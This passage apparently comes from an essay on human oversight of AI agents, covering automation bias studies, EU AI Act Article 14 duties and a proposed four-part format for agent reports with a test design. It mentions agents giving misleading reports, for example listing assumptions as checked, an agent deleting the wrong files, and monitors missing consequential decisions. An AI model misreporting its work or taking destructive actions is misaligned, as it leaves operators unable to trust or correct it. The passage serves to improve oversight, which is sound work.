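The researchers suggest that agents could present the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not achieve much by itself, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. It would at least leave a record that they had changed their minds. Turner's alternative, which nobody has tested, is to put standing instructions in the agent's configuration file telling it to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

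### Whether a better mental model helps

If operators misread messages because they have the wrong mental model, teaching them how the system works should help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested this in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) with 48 people who had little experience with AI writing assistants. Everyone wrote a cover letter in limited time, using an assistant that suggested the next sentence. Before writing, half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked.

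The researchers had planted spelling and grammatical mistakes in some of the suggestions. They expected people who knew how the assistant worked to catch more of them. Those people understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

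Another explanation is that the video taught people about a process that had not caused the mistakes, since the researchers had added them. Someone who learns that a language model was trained on a vast amount of text may reasonably expect good grammar and look for other faults. In that case, an accurate explanation of how the model works would have drawn attention away from the errors that mattered.

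The result is also fragile. The difference was reversed in a pilot study with eight people, where 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew only how to use the assistant contained errors, compared with 11% for those who also knew how it worked. Eight people are too few to establish much, and 48 is not a large sample either.

Rismani and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe than drivers who know only how to operate it. Drivers who understand the logic can predict when the system will fail, for example because it has not detected a stationary car. But an operator can predict very little about when her agent will fail from a general account of language models. She would learn more from a list of the situations in which it has deleted the wrong files.

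### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act regards some uses of AI as high-risk, such as scoring people's credit or screening job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
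- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Article 14 would usually not cover an agent that helps someone write ordinary software, but it would cover one that decides on loan applications.

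Interpreting the output correctly is a demanding requirement, and sensible after Strasbourg, but Article 14 does not specify a test for it. A provider could supply a clear manual and a stop button and still have operators who misunderstand half the messages.

Most people may be unable to remain aware of automation bias. More than half of the analysts in Anthropic's trial felt that the recommendation was mainly theirs, so they might have thought a reminder about automation bias applied to someone else. Wu's developers were also no more careful about approvals if they knew of incidents. The duty to remain aware of this bias would be more useful if designers took it to mean that the message itself should show where the operator's judgment is needed.

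### A report in four parts

Suppose an agent has prepared a customer list for a newsletter and reports:

"I've cleaned up the customer list and removed the duplicates. All tests pass, so the newsletter is ready to send."

Anyone can follow this. A reader will probably also conclude that the list leaves out people who have unsubscribed, and in this invented case it doesn't. The report could instead keep apart what the agent did, what it checked, what it inferred and what it does not know:

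| Part | Report |
|---|---|
| Done | Merged 412 pairs of records that had the same email address, keeping the newer postal address. The original records are in the table customers_backup. |
| Checked | All 86 of the program's tests pass. None of them examines the merged records. |
| Inferred | Records with the same email address belong to one person. The instructions gave no rule for this. Couples who share an email address will have lost a record. |
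| Unknown | Whether any of these customers have unsubscribed. The agent could not open the list of people who have. |

The "checked" row gives the limits of the tests because readers may otherwise assume that the tests covered everything. The "inferred" row gives a choice the agent made and a case where that choice would be wrong, so the operator can make the choice herself. The first row mentions a backup, which is the kind of information Lemkin needed from Replit's agent, and the operator can confirm that the backup exists.

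The last row matters because people rarely say they don't know once a machine has suggested an answer. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they did not know. Wrong suggestions from an AI made people much less likely to say so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. A row marked "unknown" might counteract this, though the experiments did not test one.

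A program should fill in the first two rows from the log, because a model that writes the whole report could list an assumption as something it had checked. The other two rows are harder because the agent has to recognise its own assumptions, and the monitors in AgentMonBench often failed to find consequential decisions even when that was their only task. If the agent misses an assumption, the row will still look complete, and the operator may be more confident than she would have been with an unstructured paragraph, so the four headings could make some mistakes worse.

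To test whether the table helps people who supervise agents, a tester could give each person one of three reports: the original, the table, or a paragraph containing the same facts as the table. The paragraph version would show whether any benefit came from the table's layout or only from its extra information. Asking people which version they prefer would not show which one helps them, since Lim's participants liked a format that was among the worst for finding errors.

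Each reader would first decide whether to send the newsletter, then say in her own words what the agent had done and left undone. She would also answer questions that the report does not answer directly, such as:

- Two sisters share an email address. How many records do they have now?
- A customer unsubscribed last week. Will she get the newsletter?

The tester should count readers who wrongly think unsubscribed customers are safe separately from those who make harmless mistakes. If 40% of readers would send the newsletter after reading the original report and 25% after reading the table, the test would need about 150 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

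Some of the reports should describe work that is ready to send, because a format that stops people from sending anything would also reduce the number of bad newsletters. Others should leave a real assumption out of the "inferred" row, to test whether a tidy table makes people stop checking for missing assumptions. The same readers should then see such reports every day for several weeks, because people who read the table closely on the first day may only glance at it by the twentieth. A third of Salerno's respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time.
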